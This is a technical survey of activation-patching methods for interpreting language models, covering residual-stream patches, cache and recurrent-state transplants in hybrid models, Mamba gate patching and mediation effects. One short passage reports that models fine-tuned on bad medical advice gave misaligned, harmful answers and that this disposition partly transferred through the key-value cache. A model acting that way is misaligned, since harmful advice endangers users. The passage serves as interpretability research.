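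At the last position, if recovery rises from one block's output to the next, the rise must come from the sequence mixer between them. The earlier patch lets this mixer take input from corrupted positions, and the later patch replaces what it adds. At other positions the comparison is harder to interpret, because with the later patch, the positions that follow can take in the corrupted vector through one more mixer.

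*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, used such a rise in recovery to find the layer where the answer reaches the last token. It patched the stream at that token after each of layers 18 to 22. Recovery rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55, so the study then patched that layer's heads individually, with the whole attention output as a reference. At layer 14, patching a single head's output had almost no effect when the rest of the stream stayed corrupted, so the study had to restore the stream from layer 13 at the same position as well.

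In a stream sweep, information that arrives over several layers may show up only once it is nearly complete. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) instructed Llama-3.1-8B Instruct to follow the context or to rely on what it already knew. Patching the stream after layer 16 switched the model between these two behaviors. Patching the attention modules showed that layers 13 to 16 brought in the instruction and that layer 24 later suppressed one of the answers. The paper notes that neither finding was visible in the stream sweep.

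### Why a complete boundary locates nothing

It might seem that patching the stream at every position would be a good test of whether a layer matters. In a standard decoder, the result is always 100% recovery. Let $X^{(\ell)}$ be the stream after block $\ell$ at all positions, $B_\ell$ the function that block $\ell$ computes, and $U$ the final normalisation and unembedding. Each block takes input only from the stream, so in a model with $L$ blocks the logits are

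$$z = U\big(B_L(\cdots B_{\ell+1}(X^{(\ell)})\cdots)\big) = G_\ell\big(X^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Replacing the whole of $X^{(\ell)}$ by its clean value gives

$$z_{\text{patched}} = G_\ell\big(X^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}}\big) = z_{\text{clean}}$$

and therefore $R = 1$ at every layer. Nothing in this argument refers to the task or to what the model has learned. An untrained network gives the same flat line, as does a network in which a single head does all the work. Noising is no better: copying the whole corrupted boundary into the clean run reproduces the corrupted output exactly.

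The argument also applies to recurrent models, because each later layer's recurrent state is recomputed from the patched stream. It fails if the experimenter runs the host's prompt first, keeps the memories and patches only the tokens that follow, because those memories still come from the host and need patching too.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising has to restore only a cross-section of a circuit, since everything before the cross-section affects the output only through it. A complete boundary is a cross-section of every circuit the model could contain, so restoring it gives no evidence for one circuit over another.

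Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran this experiment on TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. They replaced the full residual stream after each of its 18 layers and found about 100% recovery every time. They called this consistent with "a highly distributed representation", but it is equally consistent with any other representation. Their evidence about location comes from patching and removing single heads, where the results vary by layer. On one dataset, for example, a head at layer 5 recovered 13.2% of the gap, and two heads in later layers made the output worse.

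A flat line can also result from a bug. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), recovery in StableLM-2 was uniform across layers and above 100%. StableLM-2 stores its layers in a different container from the other models, so the code matched each layer with the wrong saved state and inserted nearly final vectors at every layer.

Patching only some positions makes the experiment informative again. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses two separate patches at the same boundary on prompts such as "Calculate: 34+52 = ". One copies the stream at the last position, and the other copies it at all the earlier positions. If the first patch is enough to produce the donor's sum and the second is not, everything the model needs has reached the last position by that layer.

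The restriction has to leave out something important, though. When *Deneb-Vritra* patched names, markers and descriptions together, recovery was at least 0.86 at every layer, although patching the names and markers separately had shown a clear hand-over. Near the output, the last position is almost a complete boundary on its own. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore treats its result of 1.000 at the final block as a check on the code and bases its conclusion on the block before, where recovery was still nearly complete even though one more block then receives corrupted vectors from all other positions.

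### Connections that bypass the boundary

The derivation assumes that later blocks receive nothing except the previous block's output. Several designs from 2026 break this assumption.

The Kimi Team's Attention Residuals replace the running sum with a weighted average over the outputs of all earlier layers. As *Depth Memory* (2026) writes it, the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,\delta_i$$

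where $\delta_0$ is the embedding, $\delta_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax. Patching $a_l$ at every position leaves the host's earlier outputs in storage, and layer $l+1$ can still draw on them. A complete cut has to replace every stored output.

To save memory, some models store only one sum per group of layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with four transformer blocks in each group. A cut after its tenth block would have to cover the embedding, two finished sums and the partial sum of the ninth and tenth blocks. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) instead masks some of the stored sources in these models and rescales the weights on the others.

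Other models use the prompt's tokens again at a later layer. Engram, the module introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), uses the IDs of the last few tokens to look up a stored vector. It scales the vector with a gate that depends on the current residual stream, then adds the result to the stream. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram modules in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). If an experimenter patches every position after block 10, the lookup in block 15 still uses the host's tokens. The boundary after block 15 is complete if the patch covers all four branches of this model's residual stream. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) tests a similar lookup, also added to the stream through a gate.

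In these models a full-boundary patch does measure something. Any shortfall from 100% comes from information that bypassed the patched vectors.

### Associative recall in seven architectures

Arora and colleagues compared how different architectures perform associative recall by patching at one boundary and three positions. In this task, the model receives key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and must produce the matching value, here 3. Each prompt had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens in which keys and values never overlapped. They trained two-layer models from scratch on about 100,000 examples, with stream widths from 16 to 256, and kept the best learning rate for each architecture and width.

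The seven architectures were softmax attention, Mamba, DeltaNet (the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet), H3, Hyena, BaseConv and Based. H3 is a state space model that predates Mamba, Hyena and BaseConv rely on convolutions, and Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

To make the corrupted prompt, the team replaced the queried key where it first appears among the pairs, so the prompt no longer shows which value belongs to the query. They then restored the clean stream at one position at the input of layer 1 (the second block, counting from zero). At that point the first block has finished and the second has not started, so each possible result has a different implication.

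- Restoring the value position works if the first block has already attached the key to its value. The second block then only has to find the value that carries the right key. This two-step procedure is called induction.
- Restoring the query position works if the first block has done the whole lookup and the answer is already there. Arora and colleagues called this direct retrieval.
- Restoring the key position works if the key is still where it started and the second block does the lookup.

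The table gives the likelihood of the correct answer, in per cent, at width 256.

| Architecture | Clean prompt | Corrupted key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
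| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the architectures that learned the task, patching only one of the three positions restores performance, and it does so fully. Guessing among the 32 values in the prompt would give 3.1%. Attention and Based used induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena used direct retrieval. H3 and BaseConv barely learned the task at this width, so their rows are weak evidence about mechanism.

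The pattern could vary within an architecture. In the Mamba model of width 32, restoring the key position gave 70.9% out of a possible 74.4%, so this model did the lookup in its second layer.

Arora and colleagues checked the result by training single-layer models. Induction needs two steps in different layers, and the one-layer attention and Based models failed, as expected. But one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for two-layer Mamba. In three-layer models, they instead patched the sequence mixer's output at the query position to find which layer writes the answer there. It was usually layer 0 in Mamba and Hyena and layer 1 in attention and Based.

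### What happened inside Mamba's block

Patches inside the block gave reason to revise the natural conclusion from the earlier results, which was that Mamba solves the task by a different method from attention. The short convolution before Mamba's recurrence combines each input with the three before it. Mamba could not learn the task when the team removed the convolution or reduced its window to one token, but a window of two was enough.

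They then corrupted the key again and restored only the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models with non-negligible performance, the convolution had moved the key's information to the position of the next key. For example, in "A 2 C 3", the vector at C carried information about A. The convolution's window at C also covers the 2, so the recurrence can store the link between A and 2 when it processes C, and retrieve the 2 when A comes up as the query. Only one model moved the key's information to the position of its own value, as attention does, in layer 1.

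Mamba first links keys to values and then retrieves the answer, which is an unusual form of induction, and Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba performs induction after all. The original measurement still correctly showed that the answer had reached the query position by the end of the first block. But both steps had happened inside that block, so patching its input or output could not separate them. Based also links keys to values with a short convolution and retrieves them with another mixer, but the two are in separate blocks. The contrast between Based and Mamba in the table therefore comes partly from where the designers put the block boundary.

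The team repeated the comparison on a harder task, associative treecall, in which a random grammar generates the prompt as a tree and the question asks for the parent of a given token. The parent may not be next to the token, so a fixed rule such as "look one token back" won't work. A comparable task in English is to complete "The chicken was eaten by" after reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork". Likelihoods after corruption were well above zero because the grammar makes some pairings more common than others, so recovery has to be measured from that higher baseline.

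Attention and Based again recovered mainly at the value position, as did BaseConv this time, while the other architectures recovered mainly at the key or the query. Mamba matched or beat the others at every width. Surprisingly, it could now learn the task without its convolution, scoring 93.4% at width 256, compared with 92.2% for Based. Restoring the value position recovered most of the performance in the Mamba models without convolution. With no convolution to link the tokens inside one block, these models had learned to link them in the first layer and retrieve in the second, much as attention does.

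These were tiny models, each trained on a single task, and a large language model may well use several of these mechanisms at once. At any scale, though, a patch at a block boundary shows where the information is at that point but not how it got there.

### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known residual-stream map comes from a study of facts, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" followed by "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the stream at one layer and one position at a time.

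Restoring late layers at the last position worked, as it had to. The new finding was a second region where restoration worked, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost on average, or 47%.

They next asked which modules had built up this vector. Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention module had "generally negligible effects", so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. These two figures are comparable because both come from ten-layer windows. The 6.6 points are not directly comparable with the earlier 8.7, which came from restoring a single vector, because they measure the combined effect of restoring ten. Zhang and Nanda later found that the peak effect for such windows was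 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

To test how the restored vector produces its effect, the team restored the stream at the subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such change. A clean vector in an early layer therefore depends on the middle MLPs to affect the prediction, and by the higher layers the stream already contains what those MLPs add.

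This is good evidence that MLPs enrich the subject's representation over a range of middle layers. It is weaker evidence for Meng and colleagues' stronger hypothesis that each middle MLP stores facts and could store any given fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the approach to Mamba-2.8b, which has no separate MLPs, so it tried editing three different weight matrices within the block.

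### An effect that no single attention layer carries

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a similar gap between the stream and its parts in a study of instructions such as "Do not use the word Paris". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often breaks such instructions when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. The donor run had the same question as the host run, but without the prohibition. Rana patched either the stream or the attention output, one layer at a time, at the position that predicts the answer. The study used 125 prompts where the model had obeyed and 125 where it had not.

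Where the model had obeyed, patching in the donor's stream raised the probability of the forbidden word by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Patching before layer 18 had no effect in either group, because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. Patching a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

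Layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, so the 0.38 is the average difference between the two unpatched runs. The shape of the curve is more informative. Recovery at the last position can rise only through a sequence mixer, so the jumps at layers 26 and 27 must come from attention in those layers. Restoring that attention output in just one layer does much less, because the stream still contains what the other layers added under the prohibition, and the MLPs compute from it.

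In prompts where the model had disobeyed, patching in the donor's stream lowered the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.15, at layer 24. Naming the word in those prompts had, on average, made it more likely.

The first version of Rana's paper reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified, so the patches contaminated one another. The corrected version starts each patch from a fresh run and checks that patching nothing leaves the probability exactly as it was.

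The MLPs may account for much of the remaining effect. When the forbidden word was the obvious answer, the last MLP added 9.7 to its logit in runs where the model avoided the word and 12.4 in runs where it did not, while the last attention module subtracted 1.2 and 0.8 respectively. Attention may therefore work mostly by changing what the MLP receives. Patching the MLP outputs would be the most direct test, but Rana did not do this.

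## Patching memory: key-value caches and recurrent states

When Zeng and colleagues transplanted the mixer outputs of layers 16 to 18 at the last position, Qwen3.5-9B looked up the donor's key in the host's dictionary. A memory patch instead gives the model the donor's dictionary, as stored by one or more layers, and leaves the host's question unchanged. Patching a mixer's output changes the stream at that position immediately, but patching its memory has no effect until the mixer uses that memory at a later token.

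Experimenters usually split the prompt into a context $c$, which contains the information under test, and a query $q$, which is the same for donor and host. Let $M(c)$ be the memories of all layers after the context. The query tokens can get information about the context only from these memories, so the logits are

$$z = F\big(M(c),\, q\big)$$

Replacing all of $M(c)$ with the donor's version therefore gives the donor's answer on any task, just as patching the stream at every position does. To learn anything, the experimenter has to replace only part of $M(c)$, such as one kind of memory, some of the layers or some of the tokens.

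### Copying a memory

Suppose the donor's dictionary contains "mango=steel", the host's contains "mango=wood", and both prompts end in "The value of mango is".

1. Run the model over the donor's dictionary and stop. Save the keys and values of every attention layer, and the state matrix and convolution window of every recurrent layer.
2. Do the same for the host's dictionary.
3. Make a fresh copy of the host's memory and overwrite the chosen parts with the donor's. Each patch needs its own copy, because processing the query changes the memory.
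4. Feed in the query and compare the logits of "steel" and "wood".

How the text is split matters. Afendulev and colleagues format the whole conversation first and then cut it inside the user's message, so the two pieces together are exactly what the model would normally receive.

They also found a bug that produces no error message. Most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored recurrent state only if the next tokens arrive one at a time. If the query arrives as a single chunk, the layer ignores the restored state and starts from zero, and the experimenter may conclude that the state carried nothing. Control runs that take both memories from the same context can still look healthy, since the key-value cache alone may be enough for the right answer. A direct check compares the logits with the restored state $R(c)$ and with a state of zeros:

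$$\Delta = \max \big|\, \mathrm{logits}(q \mid R(c)) - \mathrm{logits}(q \mid 0) \,\big|$$

In one model, $\Delta$ was 0.0000 when the query arrived as a chunk and 12.1 when it arrived token by token.

Positions need care too. Most attention layers mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position. If the donor's context is three tokens longer than the host's, the copied keys have the wrong angles. *PatchKV* (2026), a paper on reusing caches after an edit to the prompt, gives the correction for a key that moves from position $\omega$ to position $\rho$:

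$$K^{\text{new}} = \mathcal{R}(\rho)\,\mathcal{R}(\omega)^{-1} K^{\text{old}}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(p)$ is the rotation for position $p$. Values are not rotated. The correction fixes only the angle, and the key and value still reflect the text that came before the token in the donor.

Using contexts of equal length is simplest. When the lengths differ, Afendulev and colleagues start the query at the position where the context that supplied the cache ended. When they drop the cache, they start the query at position 0. Filling the gap with zero keys would change the attention weights, because a zero key gets a score of 0 and the softmax still gives it weight.

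### When to copy, and which entries

The later the cut, the more of the donor's processing the memory contains. Loos and Eberle (2026) showed in *KV-Cache Patching* that cutting one token later can make a large difference. They gave the same prompt to a base model and a version of it fine-tuned to behave differently, then let one continue from the other's memory. They tested 12 behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B, sampling 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts.

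The copied memory covered either the whole prompt except its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer so far. The last prompt token needs separate handling because the model predicts the first word of the answer from it. Keeping the donor's memory of that token but the host's prediction required running both models on it.

Conventions such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the base model even without the last token. Dispositions such as giving harmful advice often also needed that token or the answer tokens. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the base model never did. When the base model continued from the fine-tuned model's memory throughout, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format generally did not transfer, so they depended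 on the new weights during the answer.

Extending the copied part of the cache one token at a time showed that a few positions accounted for most of the effect. These were mainly in the system prompt and the fixed markers around the user's message, which were identical in every training example. These results apply to light fine-tuning, but with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to depend less on their own caches.

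A model's decision can depend on information about a token that is stored in the cache entries of later tokens. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested this with prompts containing a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and an order status. Changing the status from pending to shipped changes the right action from cancelling to refusing. Li kept the cache from the old prompt and replaced only the entries for the status. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered none of the change in the decision (−2.8%). Recomputing everything after the status recovered all of it.

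The model had already computed the decision while processing the tokens after the status, and the cache entries for those tokens contained it. In Qwen3 and Llama models, patching the eight later positions with the largest effects recovered 74% to 79% of the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random ones. The decision was less concentrated in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where random positions recovered 48% and the best ones 95%.

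Li also kept the status fixed and reversed the rule by changing one word. Copying the later entries reversed the decision (99.8% to 100.9% recovery), but copying the changed word's own entries had no effect. The later entries therefore held more than a copy of the status, which was the same in both prompts.

There are two exceptions. When the question asks for a value almost word for word, the value's own entries matter more, so overwriting those for "wood" in the dictionary may well work. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, replacing only the status entries recovered the whole decision, presumably because the reasoning tokens could attend to the new status.

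### Why a recurrent state has no separate entries

A recurrent state does not allow this kind of test, because it adds all past tokens into one matrix. A small example with Gated DeltaNet shows the difficulty. Let the keys for cherry and mango be unit vectors $k_c$ and $k_m$ with a dot product of 0.6, and let $v_s$ and $v_w$ be the values for steel and wood. Assume no decay and a write strength of 1. After "cherry=steel" the state is $v_s k_c^\top$. Before writing "mango=wood", the layer retrieves what it already has under mango, which is $0.6\,v_s$, and subtracts it:

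$$S = v_s k_c^\top + (v_w - 0.6\,v_s)\,k_m^\top$$

A query for mango now returns exactly $v_w$. But if the experimenter removes cherry by subtracting the original write $v_s k_c^\top$, a query for mango returns $v_w - 0.6\,v_s$, because the correction for cherry is still in the state.

In general, what remains of token $j$ at time $t$ is

$$\beta_j v_j k_j^\top \prod_{i=j+1}^{t} \alpha_i \big(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top\big)$$

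so it depends on the keys and gates of every later token. Someone who has recorded all of them can compute this term and subtract it, but cannot get it from the final matrix, since many different sequences of writes add up to the same one. And as with a cache, the later writes may contain conclusions that the model drew from token $j$.

It is easier to replace a write when it happens and let the recurrence continue. *WriteSAE* (2026) did this with learned approximations of single writes. In 89.5% of tests on one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, the approximation disturbed the output less than deleting the write did, and deletion disturbed it less than a random replacement did. This was the expected order, but it held in only 17.7% of tests on a head of DeltaNet, which has no decay. In that head, a single direction that combined all the earlier writes accounted for 97.8% of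 the variance in the state, so one write made little difference. The paper's explanation, that decay keeps recent writes distinguishable, is plausible, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### Separating the two memories of a hybrid model

Afendulev and colleagues removed or replaced whole memories in a hybrid model to find out what each kind contributes. In their split-prefill experiment, the model processes the context normally. It then receives the query with both memories, with only the key-value cache, or with only the recurrent state (including the convolution window).

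This works even in Falcon-H1, which stores the two memories separately although its mixers combine attention and recurrence.

The team chose four tasks that each depend on one kind of information from the context.

- **Key-value retrieval:** the context is a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, and the query asks for one value.
- **List indexing:** the context is a list of 4 to 10 items, and the query asks for the item at a given position.
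- **Language:** the context gives an instruction to answer only in one of 18 languages, and the query is an ordinary question in English.
- **Persona:** the context describes a character, such as a pirate or a vampire, and the query is a neutral question. Another language model judges whether the answer fits the character.

They used 200 examples for each retrieval task, 450 for the language task and 225 for the persona task, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The scores in the table are percentages.

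| Model | Task | Both memories | Recurrent state only | Key-value cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Key-value retrieval | 100 | 0 | 89 |
| | List indexing | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| | Language | 97 | 70 | 1 |
| | Persona | 69 | 49 | 14 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Key-value retrieval | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| | List indexing | 96 | 0 | 83 |
| | Language | 94 | 79 | 1 |
| | Persona | 71 | 28 | 6 |

Exact retrieval survived only through the cache, while the language and the persona survived mainly through the recurrent state. Recurrent models without attention can do some recall, so the zero retrieval scores reflect how these hybrids use their recurrent layers, not a limit on recurrence. Recurrent layers can also help a hybrid retrieve something by specifying what to look up, as layers 16 to 18 did in Qwen3.5-9B.

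The retrieval result held in all nine models tested, from 3 to 48 billion parameters. The result for behaviour was less uniform. In Falcon-H1-34B, the state alone gave the right language in 41% of cases and the cache alone in 25%, but the cache did better for persona (33% against 18%). The cache also did slightly better for persona in Falcon-H1-7B.

The cache did contain the language instruction. When asked which language it had to answer in, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name ("French") 90% of the time with only the cache, and its native name ("Français") 95% of the time with only the recurrent state. So the cache was enough for the model to report the instruction but not to follow it. Falcon-H1-3B did not show this reversal, and the test had only 20 questions per seed.

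Another test in Qwen3.5-4B kept either the key-value cache or the recurrent state in full, and the other only in the lower half of its layers. Retrieval needed the cache in all attention layers, and following the language or persona needed the state in all recurrent layers. The upper layers of both kinds are therefore necessary, but the test is coarse, and patching single layers would narrow down which ones matter.

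### Mixing two contexts

Removing a memory leaves the model in an unusual condition, which could cause some of the failures. The state-swap experiment avoids empty memories. It uses two contexts, each containing a dictionary and a language instruction. The contexts assign different values to the same key and specify different languages. The model receives the cache from context A, the recurrent state from context B, and a question about the key. The experiment used 100 such questions in each direction for each seed.

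Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B gave the value from A in the language of B every time, and Falcon-H1-3B did so in 99% of cases. Every model took the value from the cache, but the larger Falcon models were less consistent about the language. The 7-billion-parameter model gave A's value in B's language in 87% to 89% of its answers, and the 34-billion-parameter model did so in 71% to 72%. In the control runs, which took both memories from one context, the smaller Qwen and Falcon models scored at or near 100%.

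This is stronger evidence than split-prefill because both memories come from ordinary contexts, although the two would never occur together without patching. It shows which memory delivers each kind of information to the query tokens, but not which mixers computed that information. In Qwen3.5, three recurrent blocks precede each attention block, so the cached keys and values already contain what those recurrent mixers added to the stream.

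### False recognition

Even if the recurrent state cannot return specific items, it may still hold some information about them. To find out what it holds, Afendulev and colleagues borrowed a test from memory research. The context lists related words such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", and the query asks whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. For comparison, they also asked about absent words unrelated to the list and about words that were in it. With both memories available, these models never accepted a related absent word. The table shows the percentage of queries to which the models answered "yes" with one memory missing.

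| Model | Memory kept | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | State | 87 | 10 | 98 |
| | Cache | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | State | 45 | 0 | 72 |
| | Cache | 5 | 1 | 71 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | State | 99 | 18 | 99 |
| | Cache | 60 | 56 | 100 |

With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B barely distinguished "sleep" from words in the list, but it usually rejected unrelated words. This suggests that the state preserves the list's general topic. The Falcon-H1-7B results are harder to interpret because the model also accepted most unrelated words when it had only the cache.

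Another test used compound words. The list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the query asked about "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted such compounds 32% of the time, compared with 18% when only the first part was in the list and 5% when only the second part was. The team concluded that the state keeps the parts of words but loses track of which parts belonged together.

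The evidence for this is weaker. Qwen3.5-4B recognised only 53% of the compounds that were in the list, and Qwen3.5-27B showed no effect. It accepted 52% of compounds when both parts were present, and 50% and 52% when only one was.

### Blocking one token from another in Mamba

Models with only recurrent layers have no cache to compare with, so experimenters have worked inside the mixer. Early work on Mamba looked for the same two stages that Meng and colleagues had found in GPT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* took 400 facts, such as the sport Michael Jordan played, and corrupted each prompt by changing its subject, for example from Jordan to Pelé. In Mamba-2.8b, restoring the stream at the last token of the subject recovered the original answer in early and middle layers. Restoring it at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect up to layer 46, and then recovered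 the answer fully.

The study then patched parts of the mixer over windows of ten layers. The output of the recurrence mattered only in late layers, at the last token, much like attention in GPT. The MLPs in GPT matter only in early layers, but no part of the Mamba block showed that pattern, so patching did not identify one kind of component where Mamba recalls the fact.

Blocking one particular token from using information about another would help trace how the fact moves, but this is hard because the convolution and the nonlinearity after it mix neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. The study instead replaced the mixer's input at a token with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which hides that token from all later ones in that layer. Hiding the subject reduced the probability of the right answer most in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. Because every token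 after the subject lost the information, this result doesn't show whether the last token needed it directly.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found a way to block the direct flow of information from one token to another. Unrolling Mamba-2's recurrence gives the output at position $t$ as a sum with one term per token. Deleting the term for token $j$ removes its contribution to position $t$ but leaves it available to every other position. The original Mamba has a similar sum. The method does not change the convolution, so information can still pass between tokens a few places apart. Information from the subject can also still reach the last token through the tokens in between.

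The experiments blocked nine consecutive layers at a time on 672 facts that all the models completed correctly. The probability of the right answer fell clearly in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 when the last token lost access to the subject in the later middle layers. The words that specify the relation, such as "is owned by", mattered in early layers in GPT-2 but only in late layers in the Mamba models.

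Endy and colleagues also sorted the channels of each mixer by how quickly they decay. Blocking the slowest third had almost the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third did little. This fits the idea that slowly decaying channels carry information about the subject forward, though they treat it as a correlation.

Blocking the last token's contribution to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before, and this result remains unexplained. Blocking can evidently change the output in ways that have little to do with losing information, so a fall in probability should also be interpreted with some caution.

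### Patching the gates

Mamba-2 decides how strongly to write each token with a gate $\Delta_t$, one number per head. With $x_t$ as the value and $B_t$ as the key, the update is

$$S_t = e^{\Delta_t A} S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, x_t B_t^\top$$

where $A$ is negative. A large gate writes the new token strongly and fades the old state, and a small gate mostly preserves what is there. An experimenter who patches the gate therefore changes how much of a token enters the memory without changing what the token contributes.

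*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) used this to investigate why Mamba models retrieve poorly. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew, even when the name to look up came first and the model needed to remember only one number. This is evidence against the usual explanation, that a long context overfills the fixed-size state. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on long phone books.

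They then ran each prompt with and without the word, and patched the gates at the ten digits of the right phone number in all layers. Giving the unmarked prompt the gates from the marked one raised accuracy to nearly the level of the marked prompt. The reverse patch lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked prompt. The intervention is larger than its ten tokens suggest, because it replaces 71,680 numbers across 56 layers of 128 heads. Multiplying the original gates by a large constant made retrieval nearly perfect, and multiplying them by a small one nearly abolished it.

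To find the layers responsible, they patched the gates in layer 1, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on up to the whole model, using 500 prompts at each step. Accuracy rose gradually over the early and middle layers and then levelled off. This sweep measures what each layer adds once all the layers below it are patched, which may differ from its effect alone. Patching the whole input of each layer at the ten digits gave a similar curve, although that also changes the keys, the values and what the layer retrieves. The gates therefore seem to account for most of the problem.

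Linear classifiers trained on the stream suggested why the gates are wrong. In the unmarked prompts, the stream at a digit did not clearly indicate that the digit belonged to the requested number until nearly ten layers in, and the gates did not reflect this until several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter for storing the number had already processed it. Yarden and colleagues conclude that limited capacity is only part of the reason for Mamba's poor retrieval. The gate patches support this well because they restored accuracy without enlarging the state. The account of the delay depends more on the classifiers, which show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

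### Lookup memories

Engram, DeepSeek's lookup module, stores its memory in a table that is part of the trained weights. The same two or three tokens always retrieve the same vectors, whereas a cache or recurrent state depends on the whole context. Engram therefore has no state from earlier in the run to copy, but the experimenter can patch what the module adds to the residual stream.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* removed only Engram from a trained 27-billion-parameter model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest score on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81% to 93%. The paper concludes that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

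The contrast shows that removing the module doesn't simply break the model. But the model never ran without Engram during training. The paper acknowledges that this could distort the results, and it concentrates on these two groups of tasks for that reason. The model may also fail factual questions because it can no longer recognise the names in them, even if later layers store the facts. The paper's own analysis suggests that, with Engram, the early layers don't have to do as much to combine tokens into names such as "Alexander the Great".

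A transplant could help separate these explanations, but DeepSeek's paper reports only the removal. One could retrieve the vectors for a different name of the same length, add them at the host's positions, and see whether the model answers about the other person. If it does so even for facts that a model without Engram also gets right, the vectors may only identify the person.

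## What the effect of a single patch contains

A patch compares two runs, one with the replacement and one without. But a component and a pair of prompts allow four runs, because the component and the rest of the model can each be clean or corrupted. The effect of a patch measures the component's own contribution only if that effect is the same whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted, and often it differs.

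### The four outcomes

Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference. The model runs on the clean prompt if $r = 1$ and on the corrupted prompt if $r = 0$. The component has its clean activation if $m = 1$ and its corrupted activation if $m = 0$. Later modules recompute as usual.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | $Y(1,1)$, the clean run | $Y(1,0)$, noising |
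| Corrupted prompt | $Y(0,1)$, denoising | $Y(0,0)$, the corrupted run |

The total effect is the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

Denoising starts from the corrupted run and measures the pure indirect effect. Noising starts from the clean run and measures the natural indirect effect.

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

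The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

These names come from causal mediation analysis, but their usage varies. Some authors call the denoising quantity the natural indirect effect, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

Suppose the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 10. Denoising a mixer raises the corrupted run's logit difference from −4 to −1, and noising it lowers the clean run's from 6 to 1. The pure indirect effect is then 3, the natural indirect effect is 5, and the interaction is the difference between them, 2. For the same mixer and prompts, an experimenter who denoises would report 30% recovery, and one who noises would report 50% damage.

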